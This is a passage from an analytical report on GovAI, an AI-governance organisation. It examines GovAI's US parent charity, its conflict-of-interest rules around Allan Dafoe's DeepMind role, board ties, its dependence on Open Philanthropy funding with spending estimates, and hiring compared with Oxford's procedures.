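Fundraising is a plausible reason for GovAI to have its own US charity. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is American, and GovAI wanted to rely less on a few large donors. US tax law makes it simpler for American foundations to support an American charity than a foreign one, and individual Americans can normally deduct only gifts to American charities. EV had a US affiliate that jointly sponsored some of its projects, but GovAI could no longer count on that affiliate after leaving EV. It then needed its own US charity to offer donors the same advantages.

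But fundraising explains why GovAI wanted a US charity better than it explains why that charity controls the British one. GovAI could have had a US charity without making it the parent. Until December 2022, EV's British charity was the sole member of its American one. Open Philanthropy had also shown, through its grants to FHI, that it could support research at a British university.

GovAI's plans for growth may also help explain why it chose an American parent. In early 2024 GovAI wrote that the United States was likely to be among the most influential countries in AI governance. It hoped to hire one or two researchers in Washington and said it might later set up a permanent team there. It also expected that independence would make it easier to build a global presence. If its leaders expected GovAI to work increasingly in the United States, an American parent would have spared them a second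 reorganization.

The legal move came before most of that growth. In 2024 GovAI spent less time with American policymakers than with those in Britain and the EU, and its next big relocation was from Oxford to London. By 2026 it had offices in London and Washington and some staff in San Francisco. This fits the explanation, but GovAI might also have expanded in the US because having an American parent made it easier.

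### Dates that are easy to confuse

GovAI was still preparing to separate from EV in the first months of 2024, so it did not become legally independent in 2023. EV's trustees made their decision in November 2023, which may be one source of the confusion about the date.

FHI's closure in April 2024 did not make GovAI independent. GovAI had left FHI in 2021 and belonged to EV when FHI closed, so the closure did not change its employer or the board with authority over it. GovAI left EV seven months later.

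GovAI writes on its website that it left the university in 2021 "in order to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit", which could also easily mislead readers into thinking that the US charity dates from 2021. The charity came later. In between, EV managed much of GovAI's administration, so GovAI was not running entirely on its own in those years.

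## The director's move to DeepMind and the rules on conflicts of interest

The nonprofit GovAI allowed the dual role that Oxford had refused, and Allan Dafoe held senior advisory positions there for about three years while working for DeepMind. He gave them up in 2024, when GovAI became a separate charity. GovAI had other ties to AI companies and to its largest funder through its advisers, staff and former fellows.

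### Dafoe's positions since 2021

*The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* announced a plan for Dafoe to co-lead GovAI, but GovAI had dropped that plan by its relaunch in October 2021. He instead had the title of President, and his role was to advise GovAI and work on some of its research. He also sat on the advisory board and, according to the conflict-of-interest page on GovAI's website, chaired it.

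GovAI did not explain the change. A forum commenter had objected to the co-leadership, which may have contributed. Dafoe may also have had too little time to run a second organization.

| Date | Position at GovAI | Position at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 announcement | Planned co-leader | "Senior role", with no title given |
| October 2021 | President and member of the advisory board | Head of the Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team |
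| May 2024 | President and member of the advisory board | Director of Frontier Safety and Governance |
| August 2025 | Affiliate | Director of Frontier Safety and Governance |
| 2026 | Affiliate | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance |

Judging by these titles, Dafoe's work at DeepMind moved closer to GovAI's subject. "Frontier" AI means the most capable models, and by 2024 GovAI was advising companies on how to keep their risks acceptable. His conflict of interest was therefore probably greater in his last year as President than in his first.

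Dafoe left the advisory board between May 2024 and early 2025, most likely in the second half of 2024. GovAI still listed him as President and an advisory board member in its May 2024 staff list. In its report on 2024, GovAI wrote that he and another adviser, Ajeya Cotra, had departed when the formal board of directors was established. Neither source gives the exact date. Because he left as the board acquired binding powers, he seems never to have been a director of the independent charity.

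The Oxford Martin School and its AI Governance Initiative both describe Dafoe on their websites as a GovAI board member, but this is almost certainly out of date. GovAI's *Team* page already listed him only as an affiliate in August 2025, while the school's page still called him a board member in August 2026. Both Oxford biographies also give his older DeepMind title, and they share the same wording, so one does not confirm the other.

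### The objection on the forum

Before the relaunch, a commenter on the announcement asked whether GovAI would continue to study how states regulate AI companies. They pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, and that many regulatory measures could affect Alphabet's share price. The commenter argued that having a DeepMind employee as co-leader would give GovAI a severe conflict of interest on regulation, both in the work it did and in the work it avoided.

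Dafoe's own research agenda made the question more pointed. The commenter quoted a passage from it about the legal tools a state could use to control AI companies and how those companies would respond to government involvement. DeepMind could find the answers valuable or unwelcome.

The commenter had also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximize its share price. They struck out "legally" 90 minutes after posting. In January 2022, after looking at who controlled the company, they retracted the whole claim as "probably somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". By their amateur calculation, shares with ten votes each carried about 61% of the votes, and Google's two founders held at most 27%. How far Alphabet pursued its share price might therefore depend on what a few large shareholders wanted.

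The retraction does not affect the rest of the objection, which depends only on the claims that regulation could cost Alphabet money and that Dafoe had obligations to his employer. Neither claim depends on a legal duty to maximize the share price.

Markus Anderljung, who was helping to set up the nonprofit, replied that GovAI would continue its research on regulation. He agreed that it had to manage such conflicts, though it had not yet decided how. He thought the board would probably have no majority from industry, policy or academia, and he hoped to announce other leaders alongside Dafoe. He said that anyone with a clear conflict over a job candidate or a piece of research, such as a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behaved, would withdraw from the decision.

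Anderljung also said that GovAI's policy work had been cautious and had rarely argued for more or less regulation, which was some reassurance about its past work. But he added that GovAI was producing more research with concrete advice for policymakers, and a conflict of interest matters more when the advice is specific.

He did not expect GovAI to supervise most of its collaborators closely. Dafoe would have had little power over those collaborators, but GovAI would also have found it harder to police their conflicts of interest.

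### What the written policy requires

GovAI published its policy at the relaunch, and Anderljung invited the commenter to respond. The later version on GovAI's website names Dafoe's two roles as the kind of arrangement that needs care. It contains four rules:

- Team members and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict withdraw from the decision.
- Those with a strong conflict also give no opinions or other input that could plausibly bias it.
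- GovAI does not currently accept donations from for-profit organizations.
- GovAI refuses any donation that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

When a conflict is strong, the policy forbids any input into the decision, not just voting, so the person cannot comment on a draft or suggest a sceptical reviewer. But the policy does not define "moderate" or "strong", or specify who decides which applies. GovAI says only that it will ask people to withdraw, and does not promise to publish a record of when they do.

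The commenter praised GovAI's openness about its funders but wanted a permanent ban on company money, because even the possibility of a future donation could influence research. They asked whether the original term, "private companies", covered companies listed on a stock exchange. The later wording, "for-profit organisations", clearly includes them. But the policy still contains the word "currently", so it describes a practice that GovAI could change.

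The rule applies to organizations, so an executive or shareholder of an AI company could still donate personally. GovAI received large donations from several anonymous donors in 2024. There is no sign that any of them had ties to an AI company, but outsiders cannot check.

For a wider criticism of corporate influence, the commenter recommended an interview with Mohamed Abdalla about *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a paper that compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry as a threat to academic integrity. The comparison only partly fits GovAI, because it refused company donations. The commenter was worried that DeepMind employed one of GovAI's most senior figures.

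### A ranking of AI companies under these rules

Suppose a GovAI researcher had proposed in 2022 to rank DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by their safety practices. Garfinkel, as director, would have had the final say on whether to publish. Dafoe would have had a strong conflict of interest because he worked at DeepMind. He could not have taken part in the decision, commented on the draft or advised Garfinkel on how to present the results.

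Two other advisers would have had to withdraw. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board, according to *Leadership & Staff*, a page from LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people and organizations. Tasha McCauley was also on the board, and both left in November 2023. That would have left only two of GovAI's five advisers, Cotra and the philosopher Toby Ord, to advise on the ranking.

The policy would have been harder to apply to the researchers. Jonas Schuett, who works on risk management at GovAI, had once interned on DeepMind's public policy team. GovAI could reasonably have decided that this was no conflict, or that it was a moderate one, which would have let him give his opinion but not make decisions. People who know AI companies well enough to rank them have often worked at one, so a strict reading would exclude some of the best-qualified researchers.

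Some influence could have remained even if everyone had followed the rules. Garfinkel had worked with Dafoe since the Yale group and would have known without being told that a low rank for DeepMind would be awkward for the President. GovAI would probably also have asked the companies for information, and DeepMind's governance team, which Dafoe led, would have been an obvious contact. The policy restricts what he can tell GovAI as its adviser but does not address what he can tell it on behalf of DeepMind.

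The policy has a bigger gap in how topics are chosen. Recusal applies only when there is a decision to make, so it cannot help if nobody proposes the ranking. A researcher might choose a less sensitive subject out of loyalty to a founder, or in the hope of a job at one of the companies. The policy does not answer the part of the commenter's objection about what GovAI avoids doing.

General research on regulation is also hard to classify, because a paper on licensing AI developers that names no company as better or worse could still affect DeepMind's business more than a ranking would. If every such paper counted as a strong conflict for Dafoe, he could hardly have advised GovAI on one of its main subjects. Otherwise, the policy did not address the commenter's original concern. GovAI did not say publicly which interpretation it used.

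### The board's ties

Cotra's conflict concerned funding, because she advised GovAI while she was a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, its main funder. In the spring of 2024, while she was still on the advisory board, GovAI expected a substantial new commitment from Open Philanthropy. There is no evidence that she took part in that grant decision. But having an employee of its main funder as an adviser can make it harder for an organization to discuss how to rely less on that funder.

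Her departure and Dafoe's removed the board's two clearest conflicts of interest. GovAI vetted dozens of candidates and added Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge. Ord left some time after August 2025, and the 2026 version of GovAI's *Team* page lists only Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner as directors. GovAI describes none of the four as an employee of an AI company or of Open Philanthropy.

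The new directors are more independent of industry than Dafoe was, but not very independent of GovAI itself. Ding had published a report with its Oxford predecessor in 2018 and was an affiliate at the relaunch. Ó hÉigeartaigh had written a paper with GovAI staff in 2023 on the risks of releasing powerful AI models openly.

At the end of 2024, three of the five directors worked at universities, the kind of majority that Anderljung had in 2021 hoped to avoid. This matters less than an industry majority would, because academics normally have no direct financial interest in how governments regulate AI companies. By September 2025, GovAI's description of the board mentioned academia, philanthropy and policy but no longer industry.

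Four of the 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows that GovAI lists in 2026 work at Google DeepMind: Dafoe, Joslyn Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask. Barnhart led applied research at GovAI when it relaunched. Another affiliate, Michael Aird, runs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders. Affiliates have no formal authority, but the written policy covers them too.

### Moves between GovAI and AI companies

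Two of GovAI's core staff left for Anthropic, a competitor of DeepMind. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the nonprofit in 2021, became chief of staff to Anthropic's president in early 2023. Emma Bluemke, who had managed GovAI's research and developed its fellowship for newcomers, joined Anthropic later, according to GovAI's 2024 report.

Former fellows and visiting researchers also joined AI companies. GovAI's 2024 report lists Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the fellows' employers. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) adds Anthropic, and lists Microsoft as the employer of a visiting researcher. Others went to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded. People also moved from AI companies to GovAI, including Sam Manning, who studies the economic effects of AI and previously did research at OpenAI.

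GovAI counts these placements as successes because part of its mission is to supply institutions, including companies, with people who understand AI governance. An employee who takes safety seriously may improve a company's decisions. Many others went to governments and think tanks, including the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND.

GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship, but it does not publish a breakdown of this figure by companies, governments and nonprofits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GovAI trains people mainly for public institutions or for the companies those institutions would regulate.

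A person who hopes to work at a company has a reason to avoid offending it. GovAI's policy has no explicit rule on job applications or on a waiting period before someone leaves GovAI for a company whose practices they have studied. A current job offer might count as a strong conflict, but a general hope of being hired would be almost impossible to police.

### Advising the companies and criticizing them

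GovAI also advises AI companies directly. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to write safety frameworks, in which a company sets limits on acceptable risk and explains how it will stay within them. GovAI gave feedback on some of these frameworks that year but did not name the companies. In November it held a conference on the subject with the UK's AI Security Institute. There, 100 people from companies, academia and civil society discussed 51 papers. GovAI continued to advise companies in 2025.

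A company is more likely to show an unfinished framework to someone who will give feedback privately, and a change made before publication may do more good than later criticism. But outsiders cannot see whether GovAI asked for strict limits or helped a company defend loose ones. In the same year, GovAI researchers designed a rubric for grading such frameworks. Anyone who both advises on a framework and grades it is partly grading their own advice. This conflict can arise even if no one at GovAI has ever worked for the company.

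GovAI's published research is the best evidence against the suspicion that these ties have silenced it. Some of that research appeared while Dafoe was still President. In 2023 Schuett argued that AI developers need internal audit teams, and he and Jide Alaga examined a scheme under which developers would pause together if tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek studied the risk of market concentration in the industry. GovAI lists all three papers among its outputs, and companies could have found any of them inconvenient.

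*Frontier AI Regulation*, also from 2023, considered licences for the most advanced models and powers for regulators to enforce safety rules. Its authors included Barnhart and Jade Leung, an early GovAI leader who has also worked for OpenAI. The paper is evidence against the idea that company ties always lead to calls for less regulation. But licensing can suit large companies, which can afford compliance costs that smaller competitors cannot, so the proposal does not prove that the authors were free of industry influence.

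GovAI was more direct after Dafoe left the board. In 2025 its researchers criticized policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model. They also set out how independent reviewers could check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Experts surveyed by GovAI researchers generally agreed that several parties, rather than a company alone, should set the limits on acceptable risk.

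The timing does not show that Dafoe's departure made GovAI bolder. The first safety frameworks were new in 2023, so by 2025 there was more to criticize, and GovAI had a larger research team. Most of this work also criticizes practices common to the industry and recommends better ones. It is good evidence that GovAI could publish research that companies might dislike, but weaker evidence about how it chose topics, because a list of publications doesn't show which papers researchers decided not to write.

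### Which policy applies now

On 31 May 2026, the conflict-of-interest page on GovAI's website still named Effective Ventures (EV) as GovAI's fiscal sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisory board. Both details had been out of date for well over a year, though GovAI may still follow the rules on the page about recusal and donations.

GovAI has kept other legal pages up to date. It revised its privacy policy, where it names both its American and British entities, on 14 July 2026. The footer of its 2026 team page links to that policy and a cookie policy, but not to a conflict-of-interest policy. GovAI's website still directed readers to the conflict-of-interest page in September 2025.

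The US charity probably has an internal policy as well, because American charities must state on their annual tax return whether they have one. Such policies usually concern directors and senior staff who could gain financially from the charity's decisions. They might not cover an affiliate at DeepMind who comments on a draft about regulation, a case the older public policy did cover. GovAI hired a general counsel around the start of 2026, so it has someone who could write a replacement for that policy.

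## Who has paid for GovAI since the move

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been GovAI's largest funder since GovAI left Oxford. Its known grants to GovAI from December 2021 to June 2025 total about $15.3 million and probably covered about half of GovAI's spending from 2023 to 2025. In 2024 GovAI said it wanted a wider range of donors. It has found some new donors, but its spending tripled in two years and it still relies heavily on Open Philanthropy.

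### The $3.8 million raised in 2021

While it was leaving Oxford, GovAI raised $3.8 million for its work over the next few years. In its review of 2021, it thanked five funders but did not say how much each had given:

- Open Philanthropy
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which was part of EA Funds and so belonged to the same charity as GovAI
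- the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker based in Switzerland
- a donor who gave through Effective Giving, a Dutch organization that advises philanthropists

In December 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,537,600 over two years, which went through GovAI's new fiscal sponsor. GovAI wrote its review a few weeks later, so the $3.8 million probably includes this grant. If so, Open Philanthropy provided about 67% of the total, and the other four funders gave about $1.26 million between them.

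GovAI at first named the donor behind the Effective Giving grant. When a forum commenter asked for more information, GovAI removed the name and explained that the donor preferred to be anonymous, which the original grant letter had not mentioned. The commenter then deleted the name from their post. GovAI added that the donor was a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry, which fits GovAI's ban on donations from for-profit organizations, but outsiders have no other source for this description.

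The same commenter noticed that GovAI's conflict-of-interest page listed only Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and EA Funds as funders. GovAI agreed that the page needed updating.

GovAI did not name the FTX Foundation among its funders for 2021, 2023, 2024 or 2025. This is some evidence that GovAI did not depend on FTX money, but it is inconclusive because the foundation was most active in 2022, before FTX collapsed, and GovAI has had several anonymous donors.

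### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table below combines Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to GovAI with the two organizations' pages on individual grants. General support is money GovAI may spend on any of its work.

| Date | Amount | Stated term | Purpose |
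|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | None | General support, intended for visiting researchers |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Two years | Field-building, including research and training |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | None | Workshop on computing power |
| September 2022 | $19,200 | None | A research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | None | General support, increased in 2024 |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | None | General support |
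| November 2024 | $400,000 | Two years | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | Three years | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | None | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | None | Field-building, including research and training |
| May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | None | General support |

The grants since the exit add up to $15,344,152, not counting one from May 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions that grant but does not give the amount, so the true total is higher.

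None of these grants went through Oxford. The 2020 grant, made before GovAI left the university, went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that helps university research groups. According to Open Philanthropy, GovAI intended to use it for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgements of its committee members. Its 2018 grant to FHI did go to Oxford, but neither organization published GovAI's share of it.

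GovAI received two grants in November 2024 that are easy to mistake for one grant described in two ways. The first, from Open Philanthropy, was for $400,000 over two years. The second, for $600,000 over three years, is listed among the related grants in Open Philanthropy's *Virtue AI NeurIPS Prizes*. A copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* confirms that they were separate.

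The May 2023 grant is harder to date because it grew after Open Philanthropy made it. Open Philanthropy listed the amount as $1.5 million after an update in March 2024, and Good Ventures listed it as $3 million after another in July. At least half of the grant was therefore committed in 2024, and the March update may also have increased it.

These increases fit the new commitment GovAI expected in spring 2024, which was to cover most of its expenses for two years and leave room for growth. That commitment may consist of the July increase and the $2.5 million in Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support 2024* (2024), though neither organization has said so.

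From October 2024 to June 2025, Open Philanthropy made at least eight grants to GovAI. It did not explain why it split the money this way. GovAI may have grown faster than planned, or its new American and British entities may have needed separate grants.

### Other donors

Open Philanthropy is the only donor that appears in all four of GovAI's lists. In 2023 GovAI received large donations from the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor. Small donors gave over $100,000, about 2.5% of that year's spending.

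The Waking Up Foundation gave again in 2024. GovAI also named Longview Philanthropy and Frank Batten IV as donors that year, and mentioned several anonymous donors. For 2025 GovAI named Longview and SFF, as well as many people who gave through the donation platforms Giving What We Can and Every.org.

GovAI has not published the size of any of these large gifts. SFF's 2025 grant was $756,000 of Tallinn's money, according to *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records. Of that, $60,000 was an outright gift and $696,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations. Even the full amount would have covered only about 6% of GovAI's spending in 2025.

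Several of these donors have ties to effective altruism and to one another. Longview, Giving What We Can and EA Funds, for example, have all been projects of EV. If the movement lost money or public trust, GovAI could lose several donors at once. Adding another funder with these ties would make GovAI less dependent on Open Philanthropy but no less dependent on the movement.

### Spending from 2023 to 2025

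GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. It changed its spending categories each year, so only the totals are easy to compare. Except for the totals, the table's dollar amounts for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from percentages in GovAI's reports.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Change from the previous year | No figure for 2022 | +56% | +96% |
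| Staff | $2.5 million, with contractors | $3.6 million | $7.1 million |
| Contract services | Under staff | $0.8 million | Under operations |
| Offices and equipment | No separate figure | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Operations, including events and travel | $0.2 million for travel and venues only | $1.0 million | $2.4 million, with contract services |
| Overheads | $1.1 million | No separate figure | No separate figure |

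In 2023, overheads (costs not tied to one project) made up about 28% of spending. GovAI did not use that category in later reports, so the figures cannot show whether overheads rose or fell after it left its fiscal sponsor. The three items for 2023 add up to $3.8 million, $100,000 less than the total, which rounding could explain.

GovAI spent about four times as much on offices and equipment in 2025 as in 2024. The 2025 figure includes the one-off cost of fitting out its new office in central London, where it moved that year. Some of the increase in total spending should therefore be temporary, although GovAI was also planning an office in Washington.

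GovAI drew on $4.2 million in 2023, about $300,000 more than it spent. The $4.2 million included money from earlier commitments, so it is not a measure of new donations that year. GovAI's reports for 2024 and 2025 gave no figure for income or reserves, so readers cannot tell whether it was saving money or using up earlier grants.

There is little outside evidence for these totals. GovAI completed its first audit in 2025, for its 2024 accounts, but its annual reports do not include the audited statements. EV's accounts record spending from GovAI's fund equivalent to roughly $3.1 million in the year to June 2024. GovAI's own totals imply about $5 million for those twelve months, if it spent evenly within each calendar year.

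Exchange rates cannot explain a gap that large. GovAI may have spent some money through EV's American affiliate, which EV's British accounts would not include. Those accounts would also omit the service charges that EV deducted from projects' income. GovAI may also have spent much more in the second half of 2024 than in the first. The gap does not show that GovAI's totals are wrong, but EV's accounts do not confirm them.

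US tax returns should eventually provide a better series of annual figures. American charities have to make public an annual return showing their income, spending and senior staff's pay, though they may withhold donors' names. A return for 2024 would cover only a small part of GovAI's work that year, because EV ran it until 15 November. The 2025 return is the first that could cover a full year of operations, though it might not itemise the British subsidiary's spending.

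### Estimating Open Philanthropy's share

Neither organization has published the share of GovAI's budget that Open Philanthropy covers. One can estimate the share by spreading each grant over the period in which GovAI was likely to spend it, but only three of the grants made since GovAI left Oxford have a stated term, so the estimate depends on how long the others are assumed to last.

The estimate below has two versions. One assumes that GovAI spent each grant that had no stated term over one year, and the other assumes two years. In both, spending starts the month after the award and is spread evenly. The 2023 grant counts as $1.5 million from May 2023 and $1.5 million from July 2024. The estimate leaves out the two small grants of 2022 and the unknown amount from May 2025.

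For 2023, the one-year version includes half of the December 2021 grant ($1,268,800) and seven months of the May 2023 grant ($875,000). These total $2,143,800, or 55% of the $3.9 million GovAI spent.

For 2025, the same version includes:

- $875,000 from the increase of July 2024
- $2,083,333 from the October 2024 grant
- $400,000 from the two November 2024 grants
- $2,864,017 from the February 2025 grants
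- $1,400,000 from the June 2025 grant

The total is $7,622,350, or 64% of $11.9 million.

| Year | GovAI's spending | Open Philanthropy's share, two-year version | Open Philanthropy's share, one-year version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | $1.7 million (44%) | $2.1 million (55%) |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | $1.3 million (21%) | $1.7 million (28%) |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | $4.8 million (41%) | $7.6 million (64%) |
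| All three years | $21.87 million | $7.9 million (36%) | $11.5 million (52%) |

The low share for 2024 is probably misleading. Open Philanthropy made most of that year's commitments in the second half, so the method counts much of that money in 2025. If GovAI had spent the July increase and the October grant in full by December, they alone would have covered 66% of its costs that year ($4 million ÷ $6.07 million). Large gifts from other donors in 2024 could also explain part of the dip.

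Timing matters less when the three years are combined. If GovAI had used up every grant without a stated term by the end of 2025, Open Philanthropy's share would have been about 61%. The May 2025 grant would raise all of these estimates by up to five percentage points for each extra million dollars. About half is a reasonable central estimate, but GovAI expected Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses from 2024, so a higher share is more likely than a lower one.

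### How dependence on one funder can affect GovAI

The most obvious danger for GovAI is that Open Philanthropy might not renew its support. About 80% of GovAI's spending in 2025 went on staff, offices and equipment, most of which it could not cut quickly. By the estimate above, Open Philanthropy provided between $4.8 million and $7.6 million that year. SFF's grant would replace only a tenth to a sixth of that amount.

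GovAI also receives much more than Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, usually gives for this kind of work. Coefficient Giving described its typical grants as $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years, in a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance with a January 2026 deadline. GovAI received more than $3.4 million in February 2025 alone. If Coefficient Giving cut GovAI's funding to its normal maximum, GovAI would have to find millions elsewhere or shrink.

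A large funder can also influence what an organization studies without giving instructions, because researchers know what the funder cares about and managers know they will need to ask for more money. Open Philanthropy classes all of its grants to GovAI as work on potential risks from advanced AI. It was more specific about the 2022 workshop, where, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop*, experts were to discuss ways of governing computing power that could reduce existential risk from AI.

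GovAI's extensive later research on computing power does not show that the funder chose the subject. GovAI may have asked for the workshop money because its researchers were already interested in the subject. Its more recent work suggests that it has some freedom to study subjects not closely related to catastrophic risk. In 2025 its researchers studied how exposed jobs at American companies are to AI, tested AI tools on legal tasks, and compared the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

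GovAI's ban on company money does not extend to shareholders, which makes its funders' own investments more awkward. When Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the others. Three of the five funders that GovAI thanked for 2021 therefore had links to investors in an AI company. There is no evidence that any of them tried to influence GovAI's research, but a critic of its advice on regulation could reasonably mention these links.

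People who distrust Open Philanthropy or effective altruism may also dismiss GovAI's research because of who paid for it, regardless of its quality. GovAI could answer them more easily if it had other large donors with different views on AI.

Multi-year general support reduces some of these problems. If GovAI knows its income two years ahead, it can offer longer contracts and has time to look for other donors if a grant ends. It can also drop a project that is going badly without returning the money. About 80% of Open Philanthropy's known funding since the exit was general support ($12.3 million of $15.3 million). Almost all the rest was for field-building, which Open Philanthropy described broadly enough to include research and training. Less than 0.5% was for a single workshop or post.

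It is less clear how much of this money is guaranteed for several years. GovAI wrote in 2024 that its main funders had historically given it multi-year support. But the two grants whose stated terms run into 2026 provide only $400,000 a year between them, about 3% of its 2025 spending. The larger recent grants may also last several years, but if they do not, GovAI has to raise most of its budget again every year or so.

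### The plan to diversify since 2024

In the spring of 2024, GovAI acknowledged that it relied on a small number of funders, with Open Philanthropy the largest, and committed to finding more. It expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year to approach foundations and individual donors.

A year later, GovAI had not reported hiring a professional fundraiser. In its report on 2024, it repeated the commitment and said it now expected to make the hire in 2025. It also named several new donors in that report, so it had made some progress without a fundraiser.

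In its report on 2025, GovAI listed new operations staff by name and role, including executive assistants, a general counsel and specialists in hiring, but no fundraiser. The report also left out the commitment to diversify its funding. GovAI may have assigned fundraising to existing staff or hired someone it did not list, but it reported no result from a plan it had announced twice.

There are a few smaller signs of fundraising. GovAI began to accept donations through Every.org and directed potential donors to a "development" email address instead of its general one. It was also hiring a head of community and partnerships, though the duties it described mainly concerned former fellows. SFF's matching pledge gave other donors a reason to contribute.

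GovAI seems to raise more from other sources than it used to. If the estimates above are roughly right, the part of its spending that Open Philanthropy did not cover rose from about $2 million in 2023 to between $4.3 million and $7.1 million in 2025. Some of that may be money GovAI had saved from earlier grants, and the missing grant of May 2025 would reduce the figure. But Open Philanthropy's contribution grew about as fast or faster, so its share of the budget has not clearly declined.

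## Hiring, administration and the growth of programmes

GovAI had a core team of ten at its relaunch in October 2021 and listed 60 staff in 2026. Its fellowship for newcomers grew from 12 people in 2022 to more than 70 in 2025. GovAI said that leaving Oxford had made it more flexible, but it has not published how long hiring or grants took before or after the move. Outsiders can test the claim only indirectly, by comparing Oxford's written procedures with a charity's and looking at when GovAI grew.

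### A hire at Oxford

The University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* gives managers these steps:

1. The department writes a business case for the post and gets authorization from the department or division.
2. It confirms that it has enough money for the whole contract.
3. It writes a job description, and a central team grades the job, which determines the pay band. Using a standard description saves time.
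4. It considers whether the job would suit university employees whose contracts are ending or whose posts are at risk.
5. It advertises, ideally for two to four weeks, and a selection panel interviews a shortlist.
6. The panel recommends a candidate to the head of department, and the university checks references and issues a contract.

Oxford's model timeline runs seven weeks from advertisement to contract. The university gives no estimate for the first four steps, which come before the advertisement. The guidance dates from after GovAI's departure, so some details may have been different in 2021.

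Oxford's job grades limit the salary a department can offer. In January 2026, for example, the University of Oxford's *Research Excellence Framework Officer* (2026) advertised a Grade 6 post in the Humanities Division at £35,681 to £41,636. A donor's willingness to pay more would not by itself move a job into a higher grade. The limit matters in AI governance, where employers compete with technology companies for some of the same people.

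According to the University of Oxford's *Academic Appointments*, faculties in the Humanities Division, which includes Philosophy, need no divisional approval for externally funded research posts. Requests for other posts go to a panel that meets only twice a term. Donors paid for much of GovAI's work, so its research posts would not have needed divisional approval, and its hiring depended mainly on FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy.

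The same distinction applied during the pandemic. Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) introduced a university-wide freeze on 21 April 2020, initially for 12 months, but exempted posts in grades 1 to 10 that external grants paid for in full. The exemption would have covered most researchers on foundation grants, so the university-wide rules do not explain the tighter freeze at FHI.

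The exemption was less clear for administrators. The main text of the protocol applies it to all posts in those grades, but the summary table requires a central panel to approve new administrative posts, even those with outside funding. The most senior research posts also needed central approval, whatever their funding. A growing centre could therefore have found it easier to hire a junior researcher than an operations manager or a new director.

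Oxford's formal rules are slow but not prohibitive. FHI's former staff complained mostly about how the faculty applied them. The rules are also meant, among other things, to protect existing employees and reduce bias, aims that a small organization might neglect. The university warns that bias is more likely when managers hurry.

### A grant at Oxford

A researcher at Oxford who wants outside money first works out the project's full economic cost, which includes salaries, travel and a share of buildings and central services. Oxford also has separate steps for pricing the project and approving it in X5, the university's costing system. In the Humanities Division, specialist staff help with the budget and guide the application through these approvals.

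Once an authorized officer has signed the contract with the funder, the researcher can start the hiring process, which includes checking that the grant will cover the whole employment contract. A simple grant for one new researcher therefore needs two sets of approvals, one to accept the money and another to spend it on the hire.

### The same steps at a charity

After the relaunch, GovAI's director could create a post without asking a faculty or following the university's pay grades. GovAI's fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, still had to issue the contract and run the payroll. GovAI's own entities now do both.

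This removes several approvals, but some work remains. Any British employer has to follow equality law, check that recruits may work in the country and arrange visas where necessary. A careful charity also checks that it can afford a post. GovAI may well fill a job in less than seven weeks, or take much longer when it has hundreds of applicants to assess.

In its report on 2023, GovAI wrote that employing a specialist to run its hiring rounds had made them substantially more efficient and reduced the strain on other staff. This was more than a year after it left Oxford, so leaving had not been enough to make hiring efficient. A university centre with permission to recruit could have made the same improvement.

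GovAI now has a much larger hiring department. Eight of the 60 staff it lists in 2026 work in recruitment, talent systems or personnel management. At Oxford, the university and FHI did much of this work, and GovAI gained control over it by paying for it itself.

### Whether overheads fell

GovAI had predicted lower overheads outside Oxford, but the only figure it has since published is for 2023, when overheads were 28% of its total costs ($1.1 million of $3.9 million). Universities often state overheads as a percentage of direct costs instead. By that measure, GovAI's rate was about 39% ($1.1 million ÷ $2.8 million), so comparing the 28% with a university rate calculated that way would understate GovAI's relative overheads.

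Oxford has no single percentage to compare with either figure. It charges departments for shared infrastructure, and the University of Oxford's *Use of Trust Income to Cover the Infrastructure Charge* sets out when they may use donated trust funds to pay. The answer depends on the purpose of the gift:
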